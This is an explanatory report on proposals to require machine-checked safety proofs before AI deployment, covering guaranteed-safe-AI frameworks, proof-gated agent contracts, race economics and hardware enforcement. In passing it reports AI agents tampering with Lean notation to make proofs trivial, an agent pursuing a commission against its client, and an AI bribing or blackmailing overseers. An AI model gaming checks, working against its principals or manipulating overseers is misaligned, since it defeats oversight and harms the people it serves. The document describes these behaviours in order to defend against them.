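# Proposals to Require Proof of Safety Before AI Is Deployed

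## What a proof of AI safety is and what a law could require

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit does what its designers specified. Engineers have used it routinely on chip designs and some critical software since about 2000. Some AI researchers want to extend it to powerful AI systems and make it a condition of using them. Under such a proof requirement, a company could deploy an AI system only with a machine-checked proof that the system meets a stated safety specification. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most sweeping version, in which powerful hardware would not run code that lacks such a proof.

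No jurisdiction appears to impose a rule of this kind today, though the evidence is firmer for the United States than for other countries. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on 4 December 2026, states that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

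### Specification, world model and verifier

A proof establishes an exact statement, so before anyone can prove that an AI system is safe, someone has to define mathematically what "safe" means and the surroundings in which the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) supplied the vocabulary that most of the debate now uses. It calls this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI", and each approach has three parts.

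The safety specification is a precise formal statement of what the system must never or always do. Some specifications are easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is very hard to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

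The world model is the formal description of the system's surroundings. Without one, a specification can cover only the system's inputs and outputs. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will not print any sequence on a fixed list requires almost no world model, but proving that it will not print anything that could become a pathogen requires a description of how molecular structure relates to disease. People are hard to include in most world models because nobody can predict them well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

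Errors in the world model can weaken a safety guarantee even when the proof is flawless. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven to meet its specification over n steps will do so in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that minimum is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

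The verifier is the program or procedure that determines whether the system meets its specification according to the world model. When the result is a formal proof, the verifier relies on a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step follows the rules of logic.

### Why proofs are hard to find and cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called a checker verifies each step in order. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language MetaMath that is 300 lines of Python long and whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

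Finding the proof is harder, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. If a proof is one of 2⁴⁰ candidates, a blind search faces about a trillion of them. Splitting the goal into two intermediate results, each with a proof half as long, cuts the search to about two million, but someone has to think of the right intermediate results. This is why verified software has been rare and expensive. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which people proved correct with great effort.

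Because of the asymmetry, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI system of unknown reliability can search for a proof, since the checker rejects any that is mistaken or dishonest. Regulators would need to understand the checker, which is short, but would not have to read the proof.

Anyone relying on the proof would still need to read the statement at the top of it. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that a proof accepted by Lean, a widely used proof language, is correct relative to its formal statement. Acceptance does not establish that the AI that wrote the proof kept to the statement people had in mind.

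### Where testing ends and proven bounds begin

Only some verifiers produce a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would give if it worked as intended.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that results are comparable across systems |
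| 3 | Fills test templates at random to widen coverage, alongside current automated evaluations |
| 4 | Attacks the system automatically from outside, adjusting each input to earlier responses |
| 5 | Does the same while also tracking the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in such a way that it would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with attacks guided by internal states |
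| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Ordinary testing stops at level 5, where a clean result means that nobody has found a failure yet, however ingenious the tests. Levels 6 and 7 offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for an infinite run, which no regulator can wait for. Level 8 is the first at which a finite amount of work supports a definite statement about what is left, and Dalrymple and colleagues count levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 is the first to provide a risk bound in the strict sense, meaning a proven upper limit on the probability that the system violates its specification, given the world model. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, since people can inspect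 the checker instead of the proof.

In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is slightly generous, because on the usual 95 per cent standard, a million miles without a failure rules out only rates above about three in a million. The larger weakness is that driving conditions can change. If human drivers grow used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test miles will no longer reflect the conditions the car faces. A level 9 bound would also depend on assumptions about other drivers, but those assumptions would be written into the world model, where a critic could find them.

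The scale grades only the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7 on separate scales. If a law required only a verifier level, a developer could therefore satisfy it with a level 9 proof that its system meets a narrow specification in a simulator that nobody has audited.

### A worked example: the travel contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) applies these ideas to a small job. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent, a program that acts through tools such as booking services, to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. Three clauses must hold at every instant. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Since no formula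 defines a good hotel, both sides agree at signing on an AI model and a prompt to produce the ratings. The clauses are the safety specification. The world model describes what each tool can do, including everything that might happen while a call to it is running.

The agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock, and its tools are its only channel to the outside. Every tool call must carry a proof. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, in which software is delivered with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Here each proof covers one call, and the Airlock generates the statement to be proved. The proof must cover every situation that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses. For each one, it must show that the tool's description covers the call and that every situation the call could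 lead to, including those halfway through, also satisfies the clauses. The call runs only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise the agent receives an error message. A practical reason for not letting the agent write the statement is that, as Ciliberto and colleagues report, AI agents using a Lean submission system have tampered with notation so that what they had to prove became trivial.

In the sample session, the agent requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora and receives an 8. It then asks to book the first night for 900 euros. No money has been committed yet, so the new total of 900 euros is within the 2,000 limit. The rating is above 7, and the agent doesn't send the passport anywhere. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

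Earlier, the same agent had tried to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because that hotel pays the agency a commission. The price was acceptable, but the hotel had no recorded rating of 7 or more, so the statement was false and the Airlock rejected the call. The agent then asked for a rating twice and got the same 5 both times, because a rating stays on record once given.

The budget clause adds the price of each new booking to the money already committed and checks that the total is at most 2,000 euros. With 900 euros committed, a booking of 1,100 would pass and one of 1,101 would fail. A simpler safeguard, such as a cap of 600 euros a night, would also protect the budget, but it would block the Aurora at 900 even if the other two nights cost 500 each, for a total of 1,900. Proving each action separately leaves the agent free to choose any plan that satisfies the contract.

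Ciliberto and colleagues prove, with a version checked in Lean, that the clauses hold from the start of the contract to its close, whatever calls the agent makes and whatever proofs it offers. The theorem covers a malicious agent as well as a clumsy one. It depends, however, on seven assumptions about everything around the agent:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The Airlock's software runs as designed.
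- The routine that opens the contract, and keeps it in order between calls, preserves the clauses.
- The tool descriptions include everything the tools can really do.
- The agent has no way of acting around the Airlock.
- The Airlock's records match the world.
- The clauses are sufficient for the protection that the family wants.

Engineers can prove some of these assumptions, for instance that the payment routine enters each sum in a ledger before it releases any money. Others depend on someone keeping a promise. If the payment company lets a merchant charge 950 euros against a limit of 900, the ledger still shows 900, and the guarantee about actual spending fails even though every proof is valid. The last assumption is the hardest to establish. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that the dates must match, so an agent could fulfil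 it exactly and deliver a useless trip. They also report no trial on real tasks, so it remains open whether agents can find such proofs quickly enough and whether ordinary clients can afford to write such contracts.

### Proof about the model, the action or the facility

The travel contract includes no proof about the AI model inside the agent. A legislator who wrote "proof of safety" into a statute would have to decide what the proof should be about.

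A proof could be about the model itself, showing that its behaviour stays within the specification on every possible input. One such proof, obtained before deployment, would cover everything the model later does, but this is also the hardest kind to obtain. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy for it. They expect that the powerful systems that could meet this standard would mostly be conventional programs, written with the help of neural networks but not built from them.

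A proof about each action is much easier to produce than one about the whole system. Even a system that nobody understands can supply a proof for a step it proposes, and the Airlock shows how a gate could require one. But this protects only against actions that pass through the gate, and only to the extent that someone can describe their effects. A ledger can record the effects of booking a hotel, but not the effects of advice on the person who reads it.

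A law could also require proof about a data centre, a laboratory or a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a data centre designed to keep unauthorised programs off its processors. Its specification includes legal caps on computation and protection against break-ins. Its world model describes the security of the hardware and the separation between customers, which engineers designed and can document. They regard related devices, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, as comparatively easy early targets. But a data centre that provably runs only authorised programs may still run one that does damage.

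So the same phrase in a statute could require something close to impossible or something fairly modest, depending on a noun the drafters might not think to specify.

### Penalties and machines that refuse to run

Most safety law works by penalty. A company can break the rule and still deploy its product, but if the authorities find out, it may be fined, lose its licence or face claims for damages. A proof requirement could be enforced in the same way, or by a machine that checks for the proof and does not run without it. The Airlock does this for single actions, and a processor that executes only proven code would do it for whole systems. Tegmark and Omohundro want compliance to rest on physical impossibility rather than "fear of sanctions from a court". Ciliberto and colleagues add two reasons to prefer prevention for AI agents: compensation cannot undo every harm, and the law does not generally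 treat an agent as a person who must answer for a breach.

Hardware that blocks any action without a proof has drawbacks that penalties avoid. A court can consider why a hospital used an unproven system in an emergency, whereas a chip would block the system whatever the reason. The chip would also stop harmless actions whenever the proof is missing or late. Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving car, whose controller should not be switched off unless a trustworthy backup can bring the car to a safe state. Penalties would also still be needed to make the hardware's makers and owners build in the check and leave it in place.

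## Why supporters expect the market not to deliver verified safety

A ban on unproven systems is worthwhile only if companies would otherwise leave their systems unverified. In most industries, companies have some reason to make their products safe. Buyers who know the risks pay more for a safer product, and a company that sells a dangerous one loses its reputation and may have to pay damages. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these incentives are weaker for AI companies. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro expects companies to put profit ahead of preventing harm unless governments regulate them enough. Much of the economics behind that expectation comes from writers who were not considering proofs of safety, so it may justify some other safety rule just as well.

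### Harm to outsiders

Good brakes protect pedestrians as well as the people in the car, but pedestrians don't pay for them. Economists call a harm that falls on neither the buyer nor the seller a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Askell and colleagues think AI is likely to cause such harms. A major failure could hurt people who never used the system, and some of the harm could fall on future generations, who cannot sue. The damage could also exceed what the company and its insurers can pay.

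In an invented example, verifying an AI system is worth the cost to society but not to its developer. Verification would cost 2 billion dollars and cut the chance that the system causes a 1,000 billion dollar disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Society's expected loss would fall from 10 billion dollars to 1 billion, a gain of 9 billion. The developer owns only 50 billion dollars, so it can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss would fall from 0.5 billion to 0.05 billion, a gain of 0.45 billion, so paying for verification would leave it 1.55 billion worse off.

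Verification would be profitable only if the developer stood to lose more than about $222 billion in a disaster. Liability law can raise that potential loss, but only up to what the company and its insurers can pay. Askell and colleagues add that companies are made up of people who care about more than profit, and they treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. But in this example, those other motives would have to be worth $1.55 billion to the company to justify verification.

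### Buyers who cannot tell safe from unsafe

A company might still verify its systems if customers paid extra for it, but customers will do so only if they can tell a verified system from an unverified one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, with used cars as its example. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

In Akerlof's model, the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner knows the quality of his own car and values a car of quality x at x. Buyers would value the same car at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner and should be sold. But buyers see only the price. If the price is 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because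 the owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

AI buyers are in a similar position. Askell and colleagues compare them with users of aviation software, who cannot judge its safety directly. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor strategy if the first failure may be irreversible. The problem is worse than in Akerlof's model, where owners know their cars, because an AI developer may not know much more than the buyer. When Anthropic (2026) explained a change to its safety policy, it reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. More powerful models become available before longer laboratory studies are finished.

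Akerlof describes several institutions that reduce the problem of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of skilled workers such as doctors. A guarantee offers little protection against a harm that would bankrupt the seller. A company with a brand name has a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers stop buying, but losing customers after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Licensing is the closest to a proof requirement because someone examines quality before the sale.

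If a developer could give buyers a safety proof that any of them could easily check, quality would no longer be hidden, which could weaken the case for a mandate. Economists have long argued that when sellers can demonstrate quality at no cost, nearly all of them will do so without a law, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review this argument in *When Life Gives You AI* and find that disclosure is often incomplete in practice, with sellers publishing favourable results and withholding the others.

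They also ran an experiment with buyers. Over ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. Another group also saw a data-quality score, which gave them full information, but still delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. Their caution cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned by always delegating. Quality in this experiment meant accuracy and good data, which are very different from safety against catastrophe, and the researchers fixed the number of bad systems, so sellers could not respond. The results suggest that buyers would use a simple certificate, though they might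 not reward a verified system as fully as its developer hoped.

### Developers who lose by waiting

Verification takes time as well as money, so a developer that would gain from verifying its system if it had no competitors may skip verification when a rival is close behind.

To separate this problem from the earlier ones, suppose that verification in the invented example costs only 0.2 billion dollars. A developer with no rivals would now pay for it, because doing so gains the developer 0.45 billion. Now suppose that two such firms compete and that arriving first is worth 10 billion. If only one firm verifies, it arrives second and wins nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. Each firm bears only the cost of disasters that its own system causes. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars.

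| | Firm B verifies | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A verifies** | A: 4.75, B: 4.75 | A: −0.25, B: 9.5 |
| **Firm A skips** | A: 9.5, B: −0.25 | A: 4.5, B: 4.5 |

If B verifies, A earns 9.5 billion by skipping verification and 4.75 billion by verifying. If B skips, A earns 4.5 billion by skipping and loses 0.25 billion by verifying. A therefore skips either way, and so does B. Each would have earned 0.25 billion more if both had verified, which Askell and colleagues call a collective action problem. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a rule requiring verification even though it would not verify alone. Making verification free would not help as long as it still took time. With the costs used here, both firms would verify only if first place were worth less than 0.5 billion.

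*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more general race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team regards as a total loss. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

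When nobody knows how capable any team is, and there are n teams, the equilibrium level of safety, at which no team gains by changing its own choice, is μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60 per cent risk. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent once each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. The teams take these risks even though they count a disaster as a total loss to themselves.

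Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both the race for first place and the externality, and tries to measure the effect of each. In the model, three AI labs choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint return, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 4 per cent. By Gan's preferred average, the race for first place explains 65 per cent of that difference in risk, and the externality explains the rest. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the race for first place explains 44 per cent of the difference.

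These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the prize incentive to match the assumed racing speed, so the large share attributed to the contest partly reflects that assumption. A more robust result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

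Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The evidence was weaker that players took more risks when they were behind, as the paper's title suggests, because this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

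The race argument also depends on first place being valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Drug companies also gain a lot from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have made them bear more of the cost of failure. Tegmark and Omohundro note that drug approval gives companies a reason to invest heavily in clinical trials, and they expect a proof requirement to give AI companies a similar reason to invest in safety research.

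A race gives developers little reason to skip cheap safety measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the testing and disclosure rules in recent American bills would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, including delay. A rival that avoided this expense would gain almost nothing. Nobody has a comparable estimate for proving a frontier model safe, but the cost would presumably be far higher.

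### Firms that verify without a mandate

Dalrymple and colleagues think formal verification could in time become cheap enough to weaken the incentive to skip it. They call the extra cost of making a system safe a "safety tax". A developer that relies on thorough testing incurs this cost again for every new system, but specifications and verification methods can be reused, so each additional system should cost much less to verify.

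In the first version of the invented example, suppose that 1.8 of the 2 billion dollars is spent on specifications and tools that later systems can share. If the developer builds ten systems, verification costs an average of 0.38 billion dollars per system. That is less than the 0.45 billion the developer gains from verifying each one, so it would verify all ten without any law. It would not do so if it built fewer than eight.

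The claim applies only after someone has written satisfactory specifications, and a specification for a booking agent is of little use for a medical adviser. If rivals can copy a specification, each developer also has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Public money for shared specifications might solve that problem more cheaply than a mandate. But reusing specifications would remove the pressure of a race only if it also made verification fast.

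Some companies already pay for formal verification without being legally required to. Omohundro gives the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out cryptocurrency transactions automatically. An error can cost the participants money, so many organisations that use smart contracts pay for verification. Amazon has described using formal methods on its cloud storage and database services, and Apple published formal security analyses of a new encryption protocol when it added it to iMessage in 2024.

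In these cases the specification is narrow, such as a requirement that only the recipient can read a message, and the people a failure would harm are mostly customers, who can leave. The economic arguments imply that companies are likely to verify voluntarily under these conditions. The cases show that companies sometimes verify without being forced, but they provide little evidence about what companies would do with a general-purpose system whose worst failures would harm people who aren't customers.

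### What AI companies have done in 2026

The most discussed retreat is Anthropic's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's voluntary safety policy of 2023 committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

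This is close to the reasoning in the payoff table, and it comes from a company that had tried to resist that reasoning. But a company under pressure has an interest in blaming its rivals, and Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also gave other reasons, including the ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation.

Anthropic's account of the old policy also contains evidence that the market can deliver some safety measures. To comply, the company built filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced these and related safeguards in May 2025, on its own and at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Competition seems to have spread safety measures while they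 were affordable. But Anthropic expects the safeguards for more capable models to be much harder, and perhaps impossible, for one company to provide alone.

Voluntary agreements between companies have gone less far than a common rule would. On 29 September, six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. Gan notes that the accord provides for audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and predicts that it will not slow the race.

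### Which of these arguments call for proof

The externality argument supports any rule that makes developers take more care, not only one that requires formal proof. In the invented example, the calculation would be the same if the 2 billion dollars paid for better tests. Drug approval, the precedent that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, relies on testing in clinical trials. Anthropic wants third parties to judge whether each developer has made a strong argument for safety, but doesn't ask for a formal proof.

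The race argument also supports almost any common rule, but it matters more for proof than for cheaper measures, because a company in a hurry will drop the slowest and most expensive safeguards first. If society does need proofs, competition is therefore especially unlikely to supply them. But a rule aimed at safety may be a poor way to slow a race. In Gan's model, making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, while the common limit on capability research cuts it to about 4 per cent. Half of the danger in Gan's model comes from training stronger AI systems, which a rule about deployment alone would not prevent.

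Because buyers can't easily tell how safe a system is, supporters have a reason to prefer proof to other evidence. A buyer or regulator can check a proof without trusting the developer, while test results may leave even the developer unsure. Competitors could also check each other's proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to help parties that don't trust one another to coordinate. But the easier it is for buyers to check a proof, the less they need a law to make sellers provide one. Supporters of mandatory proof therefore have to justify compulsion mainly by the harm to outsiders and the race between developers. They also have to show that other evidence can establish too little about safety, and that relying on tests would leave too much risk.

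## The case for requiring machine-checked proof of every powerful AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that a law requiring only tests would not be enough, because tests can reveal problems but never show that none remain. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Omohundro is a computer scientist who runs Beneficial AI Research. They assume that an intelligent opponent will look for the weakest point in a design, an approach security engineers call a security mindset.

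AI companies mostly make their models safer by training them to behave as people prefer. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is useful but inadequate, because some bad behaviour remains and a hostile user can search for prompts that bring it out. This training also gives little protection once a model is public and anyone can retrain it. They therefore want rules that would hold even if every AI system were hostile. They favour mathematical proof because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem.

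### From proven code to proven machines

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code. George Necula's original version covered fairly simple properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much stronger properties. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would decide on the specification with AI's help and write the proof checker themselves. A computer would need to check each program only once, because it could keep a record of the proofs it had accepted.

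AI systems can already do part of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, presents 12,504 formal specifications and tests whether language models can write code and prove that it meets them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Success on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Much stronger models have appeared since. But every task began with a finished specification, so the results don't show how well anyone can write one.

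The second part is the provable contract, a device or program that allows an action only if a proof shows that the action obeys agreed rules. The Airlock in the travel example works this way. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar gates on drones, robots, AI chips and factories. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an AI system's answers, each of which would come with a machine-checkable proof.

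In his later essay, Omohundro presents provable contracts as an alternative to having a person approve an AI system's actions. He thinks people are too slow for that job, and that an AI could bribe or blackmail whoever held it. In his approach, which he calls "Humans-Define-the-Loop", people would write the rules in advance and machines would apply them. A company could keep its methods secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

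Contracts have to be changeable because rules go out of date, but anyone who can rewrite a contract can also remove its protections. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add provable meta-contracts, which control how people create and change other contracts. A meta-contract might set the voting procedure for amendments or require every contract to obey local law. The highest-level ones might encode basic human values. A programmer can write down a voting procedure, but nobody has a formal statement of basic human values, and a mistake at that level would affect every contract below it.

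None of this works if an attacker can open the device and bypass the check, so the last part is provably compliant hardware, a physical device that provably cannot act outside a formal specification. Examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and an AI chip that runs only proof-carrying code. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could trigger this defence to disable devices.

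Tegmark and Omohundro would make the scheme compulsory by requiring every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code that comes with a proof of compliance with safety standards. Society would agree on the standards, much as it does for new drugs, and riskier systems would face stricter ones. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would come first, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. Regulating hardware is attractive because a rule for a limited number of suppliers would also reach someone who downloads a free model and runs it anonymously. But they don't define "sufficiently powerful", and that threshold would determine how much ordinary computing the rule covered.

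In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) prefer this approach to a pause in AI development, which they consider unstable because another country could use the time to get ahead. They expect governments to act after a serious AI-assisted attack, perhaps on a power grid, and want a detailed plan ready by then. Their own scheme has a similar weakness, since a country that kept making unrestricted chips could also get ahead.

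### Six checks on a bioterrorist plot

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. A terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. AI-controlled drones release the virus over a crowded area, and social media bots spread the group's message afterwards. The scheme would require a proof at six points.

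| Point in the plot | What would be blocked without a proof | What the proof would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying AI chips | The factory's sale of the chips | The chips contain the safety checks |
| Running the AI | The program on the data centre's chips | The program is safe |
| Designing the virus | The design AI's output | The design is safe for humans |
| Making the DNA | The synthesis machine | The operation is safe |
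| Releasing the virus | The drones' flight | The flight is safe |
| Spreading the message | The bots' posts | The account belongs to a human |

The attackers have to get past every check before the release. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a one in ten chance of defeating each of the checks on the design, the DNA and the drones. If the checks fail independently, the chance of defeating all three is one in a thousand. But if all three use the same secure chip, and the attackers have a one in ten chance of finding a flaw in it, that chance rises to about one in ten.

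The proofs also differ greatly in difficulty. A newly designed virus might not be on a DNA machine's list of known pathogens, and nobody has a model of human biology good enough to prove a new design safe. A proof could show that a drone will stay out of a restricted area, but not that its cargo is harmless. The terrorists could also release the virus without a drone. The check on the bots would come too late to prevent any infections.

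Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher who declined an invitation to co-write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, raised a related difficulty in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's piece. He challenged readers to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing the misuse of synthetic DNA. A simple rule that stops a terrorist might also stop Esvelt's research.

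The scenario makes a good case for putting barriers around dangerous machines. It gives less support for a proof about the AI itself, because the table's row on the AI program requires only that the program be "safe", the word that most needs a definition.

### Verified programs instead of neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified programs to replace neural networks in most powerful deployed systems, and they don't think this would make the systems slower or less capable. In their view, a neural network's advantage is in how it learns. A small change to one of its internal numbers makes a small change in its performance, so training can improve it step by step. Ordinary programs are much harder to improve this way, because changing one character often breaks them. Once training is over, the network is just one way of doing a computation, and a conventional program might do it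 equally well.

An AI could write such a program directly, or a second AI could extract it from the trained network. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) imagines that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask him to write the algorithm as code and then verify it, rather than send him up to steer. Tegmark conjectures that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code.

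The comparison works well for rocket guidance, where engineers can specify exactly what the program should do. It is much less convincing for a system that has to advise a patient or negotiate a contract. The conjecture about larger systems remains untested.

The rule, as Tegmark and Omohundro state it, would also prevent training. A network has to run on powerful chips while it learns, but it has no safety proof at that stage, so the chips would not run it. The network could then never acquire the knowledge that the verified program is supposed to contain. One solution would be to let the training software carry a narrower proof, for example that nothing can leave the training computers except through a proof checker. Safety during training would then depend on containing a powerful unproven system, which is a different guarantee from the one the scheme promises for deployed systems.

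### The argument that only proof is enough

The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The argument for this claim has four steps:

1. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property either has a proof or can be violated.
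2. If it can be violated, a sufficiently capable AI may well find out how, and a hostile one will then do it.
3. People therefore need systems for which a safety proof exists.
4. They also need to have the proof and check it, because a hostile AI could manipulate any other evidence of safety.

If only proof can provide enough safety, almost any cost is worth paying. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world's annual output was then about $105 trillion. But if another method could also provide enough safety, proof would have to compete with it on cost.

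The first step relies on the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 and which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems. Suppose a set of axioms T describes a system, and φ is the statement that the system never does anything unsafe. If φ is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies T, the theorem guarantees that φ can be proved from T. So if φ cannot be proved from T, at least one structure satisfies all the axioms and violates φ.

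For a finite machine, a simpler argument gives the same result. Suppose a controller runs two traffic lights at a junction, each either red or green. Both start on red, and the unsafe state is both on green. An engineer can list every state the controller can reach. If "both green" is not on the list, the list proves that the controller is safe. If it is, the steps that led to it show how the controller can become unsafe.

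This works only if the description of the machine is complete. If the controller's manual omits what happens after a power cut, there may be no proof of safety, because a controller could fit the manual and still turn both lights green, even if the one at this junction might never do so. A missing proof may therefore reflect a gap in the description rather than a flaw in the machine.

### Proofs that exist but are too long to find

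Listing every state is practical for two traffic lights, but not for a computer. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. No one could ever write down a list that long, even though, by this argument, a proof exists whenever the system is safe.

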